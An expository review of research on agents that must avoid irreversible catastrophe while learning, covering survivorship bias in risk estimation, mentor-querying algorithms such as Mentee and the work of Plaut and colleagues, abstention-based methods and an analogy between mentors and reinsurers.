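An agent that is still running has never experienced its own ruin. Suppose 1,000 robots each have a 1% chance of being destroyed on each trip. About 49 of them survive 300 trips. By the usual statistical rule, about 3/h trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that a risk is below h, so every survivor could wrongly conclude that its risk is below 1%. The operator, who can also count the 951 destroyed robots, would estimate the risk much more accurately.

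Testing a potentially fatal action is as dangerous as using it. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk per use is below h takes about 3/h trials without a disaster, but if the risk is exactly h, that many trials have a 95% chance of causing one. An agent that plans to use the action N times and keep its total risk below δ needs a risk per use below δ/N, which takes about 3N/δ trials to show. For δ = 0.1%, that is 3,000 trials for each planned use.

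Survival alone also lowers an agent's estimate of the risk too slowly. If the agent begins by treating every level of risk as equally likely, after n safe steps it should expect disaster at the next step with probability 1/(n + 2). This falls roughly as 1/n, so the sum over all steps is infinite. After 10,000 safe steps, the agent should still give itself only a 50% chance of surviving another 10,000. An agent with the same record that began with a 50% belief that the action is perfectly safe would estimate its remaining lifetime risk at 0.01%. The difference comes entirely from the agents' initial beliefs.

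Missing evidence can mislead an agent even when its errors aren't fatal. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system that passes some questions to human experts and finds out whether its own answer was correct only when it does so. If the system overestimates its accuracy on one kind of question, it stops passing those questions on and never gets the feedback that would correct the estimate. The paper's algorithm therefore uses a cautiously low estimate of the system's accuracy.

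### Asking for help

A mentor who already knows the dangers can give an agent evidence that the agent couldn't safely collect itself. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. It asks the mentor more often when it expects to learn more. Because its initial uncertainty is finite, it has only a finite amount to learn, and its chance of asking approaches zero. In the long run, its expected future reward is at least as high as if the mentor took over from the same position.

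In simulations, Mentee moved through a ten-by-ten grid in which each square had a 20% chance of holding a trap that deducted 30 points at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 simulations, Mentee scored higher than its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, and it asked for help on about 7% of steps.

Mentee's exploration is as safe as its mentor, but Mentee can still destroy itself when acting alone if it generalises badly from what it has learned. The reward guarantee doesn't rule this out, because it too starts from the position Mentee has reached.

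Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, measure risk over the whole run. At each step the agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The agent's probability of survival is the product of its actions' chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. Regret is the mentor's probability of survival minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want both regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero as runs get longer. The agent never observes its chances of catastrophe and learns only from the mentor's answers.

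This is a much stricter aim than a low average error. An agent that makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 steps is right 99% of the time, but if each mistake carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, its chance of survival is 0.6%. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) studies agents that pay for expert answers and learn to correct them, and it bounds regret over T rounds by a multiple of √T·log(T + 1). That is a good result when losses are limited and recoverable. But the √T factor alone would allow about 1,000 units of regret in a million rounds, which is too much when losses can be catastrophic.

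Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's advice carries over to similar inputs, which they call local generalization. If the agent uses the mentor's answer for one input on another input a distance D away, the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls by at most LD.

### Why a few questions may not be enough

Even with this assumption, no algorithm works in every case if the share of steps on which it asks for help approaches zero. In the worst case its regret approaches 1, which means the agent almost certainly doesn't survive, although the mentor does.

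The proof divides the inputs between 0 and 1 into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and the mentor's answer in one section doesn't help the agent choose in the next. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L is 1 and the agent takes a million steps. A wrong action then has an average risk of 1 in 40,000. If the agent asks 1,000 questions, each in a different section, it still has to guess in the other 9,000 and is wrong about half the time. It therefore takes about 450,000 wrong actions, and its chance of survival is about 1 in 77,000.

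The agent fails because the mentor's behaviour can be arbitrarily complicated. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. They measure simplicity by the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the class contains every possible combination of yes-or-no answers. Rules such as "brake if the distance is below some threshold" have a VC dimension of 1. A finite VC dimension is enough only if the inputs aren't too concentrated in a few places. If an opponent can choose the inputs freely, the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, a stronger condition that even simple threshold rules can fail.

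At each step, the algorithm works roughly as follows:

1. Give every candidate policy a weight, and sometimes ask the mentor at random. Lower the weight of each candidate that would have answered differently.
2. Choose a candidate with probability proportional to its weight, and see which action it proposes.
3. Look for a similar earlier input for which the mentor chose that action.
4. If there is one, take the action. If not, ask the mentor.

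The weights keep mistakes rare, and the search for a similar input limits the risk of each one. For example, if the agent makes 1,000 mistakes, each with an extra risk of at most one in a million, the total extra risk is at most 0.1%. The algorithm can therefore keep the sum of its extra risks small without observing them or knowing L.

### Earning reward when mistakes are permanent

An agent may need to do a job as well as avoid catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues (2025) extend the method to Markov decision processes in which some changes are permanent and nobody resets the agent. They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting state. In the "Heaven or Hell" problem, an agent that chose Hell while its mentor chose Heaven would therefore have regret of T − 1 over T steps, a loss that Mentee's guarantee would not count.

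Plaut and colleagues build the proof in three stages. They start with any algorithm that learns well when someone shows it the right answer after every step, and limit that feedback to a random share of steps. They then have the agent ask for help in unfamiliar states, which makes the algorithm avoid catastrophe. Finally, they show that an algorithm that avoids catastrophe for every pattern of risks satisfying local generalization also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. Over T steps, its regret is at most about T times the bound on its extra risk of catastrophe.

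The number of questions and the regret both grow as T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)), up to constant and logarithmic factors, where n is the number of features that describe a state. The table uses this formula without those factors.

| Features (n) | Share of steps with a question in a million-step run | Length of run needed to reduce the share to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ steps |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² steps |
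| 5 | 32% | 10²⁴ steps |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ steps |

With ten features, the agent would depend on its mentor for longer than any machine could run. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It also requires a perfect test of whether a state is familiar, full observation of the state and a known class of policies that the mentor might follow. They suggest that starting with recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of questions to the mentor.

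A known safe policy can take the mentor's place. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), the agent explores under its own policy but switches to a safe one when a test fails. The test uses the costs so far and an estimate of the safe policy's future costs. No human has to be on call, but the safe policy has to work in every state where the agent might need it.

### Abstaining without a mentor

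*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) considers an agent that has no mentor but can always abstain, which earns zero. Acting earns at most 1 per round on average, but can lose any amount. The agent already has a policy that works well in one familiar situation, and its average reward changes by at most L for each unit of distance from that situation.

If the inputs' average distance from the familiar situation is infinite, then for some reward functions an agent that ignores distance has an infinite expected loss from acting in the first round alone. Caution can't solve every case. Suppose L is 1 and every input in a million-round run lies a million units from the familiar situation. Acting might earn 1 each time, or it might lose almost a million the first time. If the agent never acts, it may give up a million units of reward, but it can't find out whether acting is safe without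 risking a similar loss.

The algorithm always abstains on inputs beyond a distance of log T. It divides the region within that distance into small cells and acts in each cell until the evidence shows that acting there is harmful. For a million rounds and L = 1, the distance is about 14, so an action inside the region has an expected loss of at most about 14 units. The agent can absorb losses of that size while it learns. If 2% of inputs lie outside the region, abstaining on them gives up at most 20,000 units of reward over the run.

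The trusted region thus works like a cap on claims. It turns a possible disaster into losses that capital could cover, but only if danger grows gradually with distance. Liaw and Plaut also acknowledge that no error in their model is irreparable, because an agent that runs for long enough can earn back any finite loss. The model therefore doesn't cover errors that destroy a robot, since a destroyed robot can't earn back the loss however many rounds remain.

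### The mentor as a reinsurer

A mentor resembles a reinsurer. An insurer chooses the claim size above which the reinsurer pays, and an agent's designer chooses how unfamiliar a state must be before the agent asks the mentor. A lower threshold gives more protection in both cases, but the insurer pays higher premiums and the agent has to ask more often.

However, a reinsurer pays after a loss, while a mentor has to prevent it. An insurer knows the size of a claim when it asks the reinsurer to pay, but the agent has to recognise danger before it acts, so it won't ask the mentor about a fatal situation that looks familiar. The agent also learns from asking and needs less help over time, whereas an insurer with heavy-tailed claims can still need reinsurance after decades of buying it.

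A reinsurer offers both judgement and its own capital, which can pay for losses even when its judgement was poor, but a mentor offers only judgement. The theorems guarantee that the agent will do nearly as well as its mentor, so if the mentor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe at each step, an agent with no regret may still have only a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 steps.

Money also lets a reinsurer cover many insurers at once, while a mentor can answer only so many questions. If 1,000 agents each act once a minute and ask for help 3% of the time, they produce 30 questions a minute. If each answer takes a minute, 30 people must work constantly to keep up, and new agents ask far more often. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* counts this kind of congestion against asking. It finds that an agent that underestimates its own accuracy may give an expert questions it could have answered,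 and may also keep some it should have handed over.
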